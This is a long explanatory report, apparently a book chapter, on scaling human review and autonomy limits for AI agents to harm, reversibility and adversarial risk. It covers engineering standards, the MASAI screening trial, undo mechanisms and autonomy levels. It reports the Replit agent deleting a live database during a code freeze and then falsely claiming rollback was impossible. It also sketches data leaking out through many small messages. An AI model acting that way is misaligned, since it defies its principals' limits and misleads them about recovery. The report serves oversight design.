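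*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes grading AI agents in finance partly by the worst harm they could do. A business manager scores each agent's maximum potential harm from 1 to 10, and the firm's chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns the score. A separate score covers how much the agent does without human oversight. The riskiest agents must pass tests with deliberately deceptive inputs and extreme values, while the least risky need only a check of their outputs. However, the paper's example of the highest harm score is an agent that can trade or decide on credit without human confirmation, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. The proposal's only test is a simulation with 17 agents.

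Small errors with a common cause are another exception. If the agent makes unrelated $50 mistakes on 2% of claims, they cost $10,000 a month, and a $10 review of each claim would be wasteful. But a wrong figure in the table of excesses could take $50 from each of the 10,000 customers, or $500,000 a month. Here the rule should apply to the table rather than to each claim. Suppose a new table has a 1% chance of containing such a mistake, which would go unnoticed for a month. A review that catches 80% of mistakes then prevents $4,000 in losses on average, so it is worth paying someone $500 to check the table before the agent uses it.

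The calculation also goes wrong when the operator counts only its own losses. A wrongly paid claim costs the insurer money, but a wrongly refused one saves it money unless the customer appeals. An insurer that counted only its own losses would therefore review payments and leave refusals alone. The Robodebt scheme created the same incentive. Including the customer's loss means a wrongful refusal is no longer counted as a saving, but the amount refused may still understate that loss. Refusing a $3,000 claim may be a nuisance to a company but leave a poor family without a working boiler in winter. If the loss can't be reversed afterwards, as the next section discusses, the amount refused understates it further.

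Some harms also violate people's rights, and compensation doesn't fully repair them. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 4% of small claims written by non-native speakers and 2% of other small claims. With $200 at stake, the rule never justifies a review, yet the insurer may be breaking discrimination law, and it would be treating people unfairly even if it were acting legally. Reviewing claims one at a time could easily miss the pattern, so the insurer has to compare error rates between groups.

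Cost calculations are better used to find the cheapest checks that meet a minimum standard set in advance, such as equal error rates within a stated margin, than to put a price on rights. One objection is that any limited budget already puts an implicit price on rights, and that stating it openly is more honest. This is partly true, because money spent investigating one kind of unfairness isn't available for another. But an open price would also let the insurer keep a discriminatory process whenever correcting it cost more than the estimated harm.

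### Graded rigour in safety engineering

Safety engineers have long matched the rigour of their work to the consequences of failure. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each applies to a particular safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank is too high. At level 1, a function needed no more than once a year must fail fewer than one in 10 times it is needed. The limit is one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

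Engineers work out the level from the risk that remains without the safety function. Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years if nothing closed the valve, and its owner considers one burst in 5,000 years tolerable. The function may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires level 2. If more people lived nearby, the tolerable frequency would be lower and the required level could be higher.

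Besides requiring a low failure rate, the standard recommends stricter methods of design and testing as the level rises, because design faults in software are hard to express as a probability. The safety assessment must also be more independent at higher levels. Someone independent of the project can carry it out at level 1, but level 4 calls for an independent organisation.

DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must verify the result.

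| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Verified independently | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No required share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

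DO-178C's levels A and B have almost the same objectives, but level A requires independent verification of far more of them. The requirements don't depend on how likely a programming mistake is. This avoids relying on a probability that nobody can measure, but it requires a lot of expensive work on software that may already be correct.

A grade is unreliable if it rests on a poor judgement of the consequences. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. That rating helped to justify using a single sensor. In this way, counting on a human check can make the stakes seem lower and so remove other protections.

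Before deploying an AI model, an insurer can decide what the worst credible error would be for each kind of claim, and require more evidence and more independent checks where that error is worse. It can't simply apply DO-178C, the aviation software standard, because testing every statement in the program that runs a neural network reveals little about the network's answers. Most of the network's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training.

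### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial in breast screening has tested adjusting checks to risk. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used an AI risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two should read a scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports the early results.

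Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% of scans scored 10. If the program could not score a scan, it went to standard double reading.

The program also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists switched on these marks only after reading the scan without them, but they could see the risk score from the start, so their judgements were not independent of the AI system. Lång and colleagues allowed radiologists to see the score because they expected them to miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

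The screening figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The figures for interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of the last one, come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
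|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind would never have harmed the patient. The number of lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

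Interval cancers are the more important test, because they include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it increased interval cancers by no more than 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction.

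Gommers and colleagues also found that screening detected 80.5% of all cancers found by the end of follow-up in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may still save lives, but only longer follow-up can show whether it does.

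Results from the first 40,000 women in the AI group show the case for moving second readings to high-risk scans most clearly. Radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7, one per 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and one per 14 with a score of 10. Suppose a first reader finds 80% of cancers and a second finds half of the rest. The second reader would then find one more cancer per 125 or so scans with a score of 10, but only one per 40,000 or so with scores of 1 to 7.

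MASAI adjusted checks to the probability of cancer, which is only one part of the review rule. It did not test adjusting checks to different stakes, because a missed cancer is about equally serious whatever the scan's score. The trial also both moved second readings to high-risk scans and gave radiologists the program's marks and scores. The marks may be the main reason more cancers were found, so the trial supports the combination but can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers according to risk.

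A radiologist still read every scan, and no woman was recalled on the program's score alone. This mattered most for the 490 scans in the early results that the program rated extremely high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically could have caused up to 301 more false alarms. According to ecancer, Gommers said the results do not support replacing professionals with AI, because the method still needs at least one radiologist per scan.

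A Spanish trial went further and let AI clear low-risk scans without a human reader. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared this strategy with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, it also recalled 15% more women and failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate. The trial's main measures didn't include interval cancers, so it provides weaker evidence than MASAI about cancers that both strategies missed.

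MASAI's results may not carry over to other programmes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced readers. Cost-effectiveness is still unknown. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI, and they call for continued monitoring of its performance.

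An insurer that has two clerks read each of its 10,000 monthly claims could follow MASAI and keep the second reading only for the riskiest 7.2%. Its clerks would then do 10,720 readings a month instead of 20,000. For an insurer whose agent decides most claims alone, the same arrangement would add 10,720 readings a month, and MASAI offers no evidence about which of those it could safely skip.

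## Which actions can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects in an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. Reversibility is a matter of degree, because repairs vary in how much time and money they take and in how much of the earlier state they restore. For example, an insurer can correct a wrongful refusal by paying the claim a month later, but a family with a broken boiler will have spent that month without heating. The harm from a wrong decision therefore depends partly on how fully someone can undo it.

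Undoing an action is often easier than undoing its consequences. If an employee deletes a file and restores it from a copy before anyone needs it, the deletion has no lasting effect. If the employee sends a message to the wrong person, they can send a correction, but the recipient has still read the message. Compensation leaves the consequences in place and gives the injured person something in return.

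For an exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of changes may provide the record without the ability to restore it. They grade AI agents' actions on a five-level scale:

- no effect
- exactly restorable
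- compensable at a known and limited cost
- hard to recover
- irreversible

An action with several effects gets the grade of the effect that is hardest to undo. When the insurer's agent refuses a claim, a clerk can restore the entry in the claims system, but the customer will still have read the refusal letter.

The following mistakes differ mainly in what remains after the repair.

| Mistake | Repair | What remains | Possible compensation |
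|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer charges a premium twice | Refund the second charge | Bank fees, or a rent payment that failed in the meantime | Pay the fees |
| The insurer refuses a valid claim | Pay it later | A month without heating | Pay interest and the cost of a heater |
| The insurer publishes a customer's diagnosis | Delete the page | What readers know, and any copies they made | Pay damages |
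| A surgeon removes a healthy kidney | None | The loss of the kidney | Pay for care and lost income |

Similar actions can have very different grades. The insurer can make a published password useless by changing it, but it can't change a published diagnosis. Even the same command can have different grades. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The insurer therefore can't grade its agent's actions by command name alone.

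### The commit point

The commit point is the last moment someone can stop or undo an action. The commit point for a letter is when it is posted, and for a deleted record it is when the last backup containing the record expires. One decision can have several commit points, because the payment, letter and database entry it triggers each have their own.

An undo helps only if the fault is found before the commit point. If the insurer keeps backups for 30 days and finds a fault after six months, the backups no longer contain the original records. The insurer can solve this problem by finding faults sooner or keeping backups for longer.

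*Cordon* (2026) classifies safeguards for AI agents by when they determine whether an effect may become permanent or externally visible. This can happen before the agent plans, when it calls a tool, while the tool runs, just before the result is released, or afterwards. Early safeguards can prevent damage but have less information about what the agent does, while later ones have more but may act too late. This favours placing the most thorough check shortly before an effect becomes permanent or visible. The section on human judgement discusses who should decide at that point.

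### The value of waiting

Economists studying land worked out the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry analysed irreversible decisions whose future benefits are uncertain. An owner who preserves a forest this year can use any new information about its value when deciding whether to clear it next year. If the owner has already cleared it, that information comes too late to preserve it.

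Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let *P* be the benefit of preserved land in the second period and *D* the benefit of developed land, both uncertain at first. An owner who has to choose now can do no better than pick the option with the higher average, max{E[*P*], E[*D*]}. An owner who waits and learns the true values can pick the better option in each case, which is worth E[max{*P*, *D*}] on average. The difference is

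E[max{*P*, *D*}] − max{E[*P*], E[*D*]}

This is the quasi-option value, and it is never negative, because a choice made with more information can't be worse on average. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. The owner still has to weigh it against the first-period losses from delay.

Suppose the insurer's agent proposes to delete 5,000 customer records that look like duplicates. There is a 90% chance that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them saves $10,000. Otherwise they belong to separate customers, and deleting them costs the insurer $50,000. Staff could first spend $1,000 on a trial that shows whether the records are duplicates.

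| Choice | If the records are duplicates | If they are not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now, with no way to undo it | +$10,000 | −$50,000 | +$4,000 |
| Wait for the trial | +$9,000 | −$1,000 | +$8,000 |
| Delete now, with a way to undo it | +$10,000 | −$5,000 | +$8,500 |

If the action can't be undone, the information from the trial is worth $5,000 before subtracting the trial's $1,000 cost, so waiting is better. If a saved copy of the database limits the total loss in the bad case to $5,000, the information is worth only $500, and the trial is no longer worth running. Making an action reversible can therefore substitute for examining it beforehand.

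Waiting has value only if it brings information that could change the decision. If staff spent the $1,000 on a delay and learned nothing, the average gain would fall from $4,000 to $3,000. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But an insurer may be able to learn how a new agent handles storm claims only by letting it decide some. In that case, a small trial with reversible decisions is more useful than a delay.

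The value of waiting can also be small compared with errors in the other figures. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than correctly valuing the forest's benefits. The insurer should check that $50,000 is a reasonable estimate of its loss before it refines the calculation.

### How engineers make actions reversible

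Engineers can make an action reversible by delaying its commit point or by preparing a repair in advance. The main methods would work as follows for the insurer.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a refusal letter, which stays in the system until someone releases it | It helps only if someone or something checks the draft |
| Separate test system | The agent tries a change on a copy of the customer database and has no access to the live one | The copy may differ from the live system |
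| Snapshot | The system saves the database before each change | Restoring it can erase later work |
| Delayed execution | Payments wait in a queue until 5 p.m. | Customers wait for their money |
| Holding period | Deleted records stay in a recycle bin for 30 days | Nobody may notice the mistake in time |
| Compensating transaction | A refund offsets a duplicate charge | It leaves the consequences of the charge in place |

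*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for building an undo feature into systems that carry out language models' actions. It argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it, so its system lets the model act first and a person approve or undo the result afterwards. If an action can't be undone, the system limits the possible damage, for example by letting the model read e-mails but not send them.

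GoEX, a design by Patil and colleagues, offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The model can write a second command that cancels the first and test both on a small mock database. This lets other users continue working, but the model may write the wrong command. Alternatively, the system can keep the database transaction open until the user commits it, which guarantees that the earlier state can be restored but slows the system down. The paper also proposes that more services offer dry runs, which preview a change without making it. It does not measure how often GoEX's undo worked.

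Later systems have made snapshots fast enough to take often. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its snapshots added 14.5% to running time. *Planarian* (2026) saves an agent's workspace after every tool call. This added 1% to running time on system-administration tasks, where full snapshots added 20%, and less than 3% on build and configuration tasks, where full snapshots added 59%.

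Restoring a snapshot can't take back anything that has left the system, so external actions need a different method. *Atomix* (2026) holds irreversible actions back until the whole task is ready to commit, and cancels them if the task fails. In a test, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) applies a similar idea to files by giving each agent its own staged view of a shared workspace.

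Once an external action has taken effect, only a further action can offset it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing* gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a check. Restoring the agent's files doesn't cancel the rental, so the system also has to tell the provider to shut the server down.

A compensating transaction requires knowing what happened, which is difficult when a confirmation gets lost. Suppose the agent orders a payment and the bank makes it, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error message, and if it tries again, the bank pays the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated such failures with two small open models. The models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but when a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply trying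 again duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

The usual way to prevent duplicates is to attach a unique number to each request, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. On the three tasks where the receiving system supported this, the models always recovered. Five other tasks had no protection against repeats, and retrying produced duplicates in every trial, with or without the number. Commercial models showed a similar gap between ordinary success and recovery. An insurer could use the claim number as the unique number, but would have to confirm that its bank rejects a second payment with the same number.

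### Measured recovery

An agent that can return to an earlier state completes more long tasks. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and its context, the text it works from, at every step. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier step, restores both, and continues with a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a test on 50 runs where the agent had repeatedly failed the same requirement, telling it to continue with a different approach rescued 8% of the runs, while letting it rewind rescued 30%.

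How far back the agent goes also affects its success rate. On another set of tasks, it succeeded 83.1% of the time when it could return to a chosen step, 78.7% when it continued without going back, and 70.8% when it restarted from the beginning with notes on its earlier attempts. Restarting removes errors from the agent's context, but it also discards finished work. In one example, the agent had repaired a software library and then accidentally overwrote six test files. Restarting recovered the files but lost the repairs, while rewinding to just before the overwrite kept both.

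An incomplete undo can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound only the context and left the files as they were, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without any rewinding. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that if a rollback restores only the files, a running program may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews STRATUS, a 2025 system whose agents diagnose and repair faults in cloud services and can roll a service back to a safe state if a repair fails. On two benchmarks, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, although parts of its design other than rollback may have contributed to the gain.

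Restoring an earlier state can destroy work that other people have done since. An insurer that restored its customer database from the previous day's backup, for example, would lose any claims entered since then. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a user then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the user's change every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the user's change, and when both had changed the same line, the merge stopped without altering the file. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original state would not have revealed the loss.

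A repair can also be irreversible. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, passwords have leaked into the history of a software project, and some coworkers' unfinished work survives only in old versions of the files. An agent that purges the passwords before recovering this work destroys it permanently. The insurer should therefore take a snapshot before a repair as well as before the original action.

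### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), it also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted his live database anyway. In messages quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had violated its instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". These messages are generated text and don't establish why it deleted the database.

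According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Analytics India Magazine reported the deletion as irreversible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about the available options (Fortune, 2025). A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

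Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Analytics India Magazine also lists a one-click restore from backups and mandatory agent access to Replit's internal documentation. Separating the databases keeps an agent in development from reaching live data, and access to the documentation could reduce false statements about rollback.

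Ghanem concludes that reversibility, rather than the agent's instructions, was the safeguard that mattered. The instructions failed, but the saved copy limited the damage. Separate databases would have been better than either, because Lemkin would not have had to find out that the data could be recovered.

Other users have been less fortunate. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent deleted the only copy of a user's experiment. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) covers public reports about 50 agent systems. Of 128 reports of recovery mechanisms in real use, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 are unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in only 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint did so in 1 of 27. Some rollbacks also discarded users' work. Most of the evidence comes from problems posted on the software site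 GitHub, where people rarely report that a recovery went well, so these figures aren't failure rates. They do show that a rollback feature doesn't guarantee a recovery like Lemkin's.

### Delay, failed undo and carelessness

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the insurer holds a claim for a damaged roof while it gathers evidence, rain may ruin the rooms below. The OECD similarly notes that governments may be unable to recover money spent on reducing emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. The calculation can include this harm in the cost of waiting. In the example of the duplicate records, waiting is better than an irreversible deletion only if it costs less than $5,000. If the duplicates would cause $6,000 in mistaken payments during the trial, the insurer should delete them at once, even if it can't undo the deletion.

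An undo may also fail. If it works with probability *r*, and the insurer otherwise loses the full $50,000, deleting the records now is worth $4,000 + $4,500*r* on average. This exceeds the $8,000 from waiting only if *r* is above 89%. *r* also depends on the chance that staff discover the mistake in time. If they notice 90% of wrong deletions before the snapshot expires, and 95% of restorations work, *r* is 85.5% and waiting is better.

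The insurer can estimate how often restorations work by practising them. Even if staff noticed every mistake in time, the insurer would need 26 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 89%. The drills should include cases where someone has changed the data since the snapshot, because a simple restoration would lose those changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that researchers often describe rollback but almost never measure recovery. It recommends introducing faults deliberately and recording how often recovery succeeds, how much data is lost and what resources recovery requires.

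An easy undo may make people careless. If the insurer's staff examine proposed deletions less closely because they can restore the records, more of the deletions will be wrong. In the example, deleting now with an undo is worth $8,500 when 10% of such proposals are wrong but $7,900 when 14% are, less than careful staff would gain by waiting. The size of this effect is unknown because the experiments above measured only whether systems could restore an earlier state. The insurer can monitor the effect by counting every undone action as an error, even if the repair was cheap.

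Carelessness is especially risky when people review actions only afterwards, as in GoEX. If nobody looks at a deletion during its 30-day holding period, it becomes permanent just as if someone had approved it. For its most harmful actions, the insurer can instead have the system restore the records unless someone confirms the deletion.

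## Limits on what an AI system may do alone

An AI system's autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its ability. The insurer's agent may be able to settle house fire claims as well as a senior clerk, but the insurer can still make it ask before every payment. A system with modest abilities can also run unattended if its job is narrow. The paper gives the example of an agent that works through large numbers of sums in the background with a calculator as its only tool.

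Limiting autonomy is different from limiting tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow its "action-space". An agent that can read the customer database but not write to it can't delete a record, however freely it plans its work. An agent that controls a whole computer can do nearly everything a clerk could do there, so the insurer depends much more on rules about when the agent must ask. Taking away tools that the agent doesn't need is the simplest limit, and it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

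### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied such a scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) recounts their argument that the right level depends on the function and on how serious an error would be. The insurer could let its agent collect repair estimates and compare them with the policy on its own, but have a clerk decide whether to pay.

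Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents around five roles that a user can have:

- **Operator:** the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can steer it but may not be able to take over directly.
- **Approver:** the agent asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set sum.
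- **Observer:** the agent works without approval, though people may audit it afterwards.

The descriptions of the last two roles follow IMDA, which adapted the scale for its guidance.

One level for a whole agent is too coarse. While handling a single claim, the insurer's agent reads a policy, writes to the customer and makes a payment. A level strict enough for the payment would require a clerk to approve the reading of every policy, while one loose enough for the reading would let the agent pay any sum alone. Bahidika therefore assigns limits to individual actions, unlike the EU's AI Act, which sorts whole systems into four risk categories. Context matters too, because an e-mail that is harmless inside a test system may do damage when sent from an executive's account.

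Some products already restrict which actions an AI agent may take alone. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as e-mail only while the user watches, and declines some high-risk tasks.

### A rule for choosing the level

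Ghanem proposes a complete rule for deriving the highest permitted level from five properties of an action:

- how much harm a wrong action could do
- whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it
- whether a competent person has time to review it
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an adversary can influence the action's inputs or the AI system itself

At level 0, a person does the work and the system at most supplies information. The conditions for the other levels are as follows.

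| Highest level | What the system may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4, full autonomy | Act, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Undoing the action is fast and automatic, possible harm is low, an independent check exists, and adversaries have little influence |
| 3, bounded autonomy | Act within preset limits while a person can stop it | There is no time for review, but an undo or an independent check exists. Alternatively, the action meets all but one of the conditions for level 4 |
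| 2, approved autonomy | Act after a person approves the action | Possible harm is high or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| 1, advisory | Propose an action for a person to decide on and carry out | No good independent check exists, and either possible harm is high or adversaries have influence |

At level 2, a person is "in the loop" and approves each action. At level 3, a person is "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight come from confusing the two.

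The insurer could apply the rule to four of its agent's actions. For the emergency payment, we assume a policy that promises a temporary roof cover to any customer who reports roof damage after a recorded storm.

| Action | Possible harm | Undo | Time for review | Independent check | Adversary's influence | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the official weather record to a storm claim | Low | Yes | Yes | A program matches date and place | Low | 4 |
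| Pay $500 for a roof cover during the night | Low | Usually, by deducting it from the settlement | No | A program checks the policy and the weather record | High | 3 |
| Refuse a $400,000 fire claim because the policy had expired | High | Only in part | Yes | A program compares the dates | Low | 2 |
| Refuse a $3,000 claim as suspected fraud | High | Only in part | Yes | None | High | 1 |

Both refusals could deprive a customer of money the insurer owes, but they get different levels because a program can check an expiry date but not a suspicion. The suspected fraud meets the conditions for both level 1 and level 2. Ghanem doesn't explain which level should apply, so the table uses the more cautious one.

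Under this rule, people always decide whether to change the specification, widen the system's limits, accept the remaining risk, replace a model or switch off a control. The agent could draft a correction to the insurer's mistaken 30-day limit for storm claims, but only those responsible for the instructions could adopt it.

Nobody has tested whether the proposed rule reduces harm. Ghanem designed it for software security and warns that physical systems, where actions often cannot be undone, would need separate treatment. He also leaves each organisation to define "low" and "high", so two insurers could assign different levels to the same refusal. An insurer that treated every refusal as hard to undo would need its clerks to approve all 2,000 a month, including small ones below the review threshold calculated earlier.

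The five properties also leave out how often the agent is wrong. An agent that misreads one expiry date in ten gets the same level as one that misreads one in a thousand. Ghanem accepts an AI system as an independent check if its coincident-failure ratio is close to 1, but a check can fail independently of the agent and still miss half of all errors. An insurer that used the rule would benefit from adding a maximum error rate for the agent and a maximum miss rate for the check.

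### Action envelopes

Level 3 relies on an action envelope, a set of limits within which the agent may act without asking. Someone accountable for the process chooses the limits in advance. For emergency roof covers, the envelope might allow one payment of up to $500 per policy, only after a recorded storm and only to the bank account already on file. The agent makes such payments at once, and clerks audit a sample later. A request outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent must not carry it out.

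An envelope lets people make the decision earlier, when there is no hurry. Ghanem's examples from computer security include a block on a suspicious source of traffic that expires automatically, and the release of a tested patch to a few machines with automatic rollback. He intends envelopes for actions that an organisation can undo within an acceptable time. The table of his rule is looser, because it also permits level 3 for an urgent action that nobody can undo, provided an independent check exists. An insurer should probably follow the stricter version for anything that could do serious harm.

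The limits have to work even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. Replit's agent deleted a database during a declared code freeze, and Knight Capital's account limit did not stop any orders when trading exceeded it. The insurer should build the $500 limit into its payment system, where the agent can't change it. In a case study that Bengio and colleagues cite, IMDA similarly recommends running kill switches and other critical safeguards outside the agent's reach.

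An agent that reaches a limit can be restricted instead of shut down. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM design whose responses range from slowing the agent's use of tools, to cutting it off from sensitive systems, to shutting it down permanently in critical cases. The insurer could likewise suspend emergency payments while the agent continues to sort claims.

### Small actions that add up

A limit on the size of each action doesn't limit the combined effect of many actions. If an AI agent can pay insurance claims of up to $500 without approval, a group of fraudsters that reports 400 damaged roofs in one night after a storm could collect $200,000. The group would only have to lie about the damage, since the storm and the policies are real.

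Bahidika calls this problem tier laundering. Her framework assigns each action to one of four tiers according to its stakes and how hard it is to undo:

- **Auto:** the agent acts and the system keeps a record, as when it looks up an order.
- **Notify:** the agent acts, but the user is told at once and can revoke the action. An example is a standard reply to a customer.
- **Approve:** a person approves the action beforehand, as with a refund.
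- **Forbid:** the agent may not act, or several people must authorise it. An example is changing a legal agreement.

An agent could steal data by reading a file of passwords, which is normally an "auto" action, and then sending its contents out in 25 small messages that each look harmless. Bahidika proposes counting an agent's recent changes, external messages and reads of sensitive files, and requiring approval for the next action once any count passes its threshold. Known harmful sequences would also raise the tier. She has not tested this detector and considers doing so the most important next step.

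Her sketch keeps a separate count for each session, so it would miss the roof fraud if the agent handled each of the 400 claims in its own session. The insurer needs a count across all sessions, customers and copies of the agent.

An action budget caps the money, time or number of actions that an agent may use before someone has to renew its authority. Suppose the insurer normally makes four emergency payments a day and sets the daily budget at ten payments, or $5,000. If requests arrive independently, normal demand would exceed the budget about once a year. The fraudsters would get at most $5,000, instead of $200,000, before a person looked at the claims.

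However, requests for roof covers come in clusters, because one storm damages many roofs. After such a storm, the agent could use up its budget within an hour, and the next family would have to wait while rain came in. The insurer would need someone on call to renew the budget, or it could raise the budget in proportion to the number of insured homes in the storm's path.

Budgets are most useful for irreversible actions, because an audit can't recover those losses. In the earlier example, wrongly deleting 5,000 customer records cost $50,000, or $10 a record. An agent that needs approval only for large deletions could delete the same records one at a time without approval. A budget of 100 permanent deletions a month would limit the loss to $1,000 a month, whatever caused the mistake. Records in a recycle bin should count towards this budget unless someone checks them before the system empties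 the bin.

### The pilot on 177 incidents

Bahidika tested her tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems. She used 177 incidents for which annotators had rated both the system's autonomy and the harm. Her method placed 121 incidents in "auto", 9 in "notify", 6 in "approve" and 41 in "forbid". Of the 41 incidents with the most serious harm, 26 involved medium or high autonomy. She argues that enforcing the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in these 26.

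The pilot gives little support for that conclusion. Bahidika assigned tiers based on the harm that had already happened and placed every incident of serious harm in "forbid", but an insurer has to choose a tier before it knows the outcome. The pilot also left out reversibility, one of the two properties the framework is based on. Because it covered only incidents, it can't show how many useful, harmless actions the same limits would have blocked.

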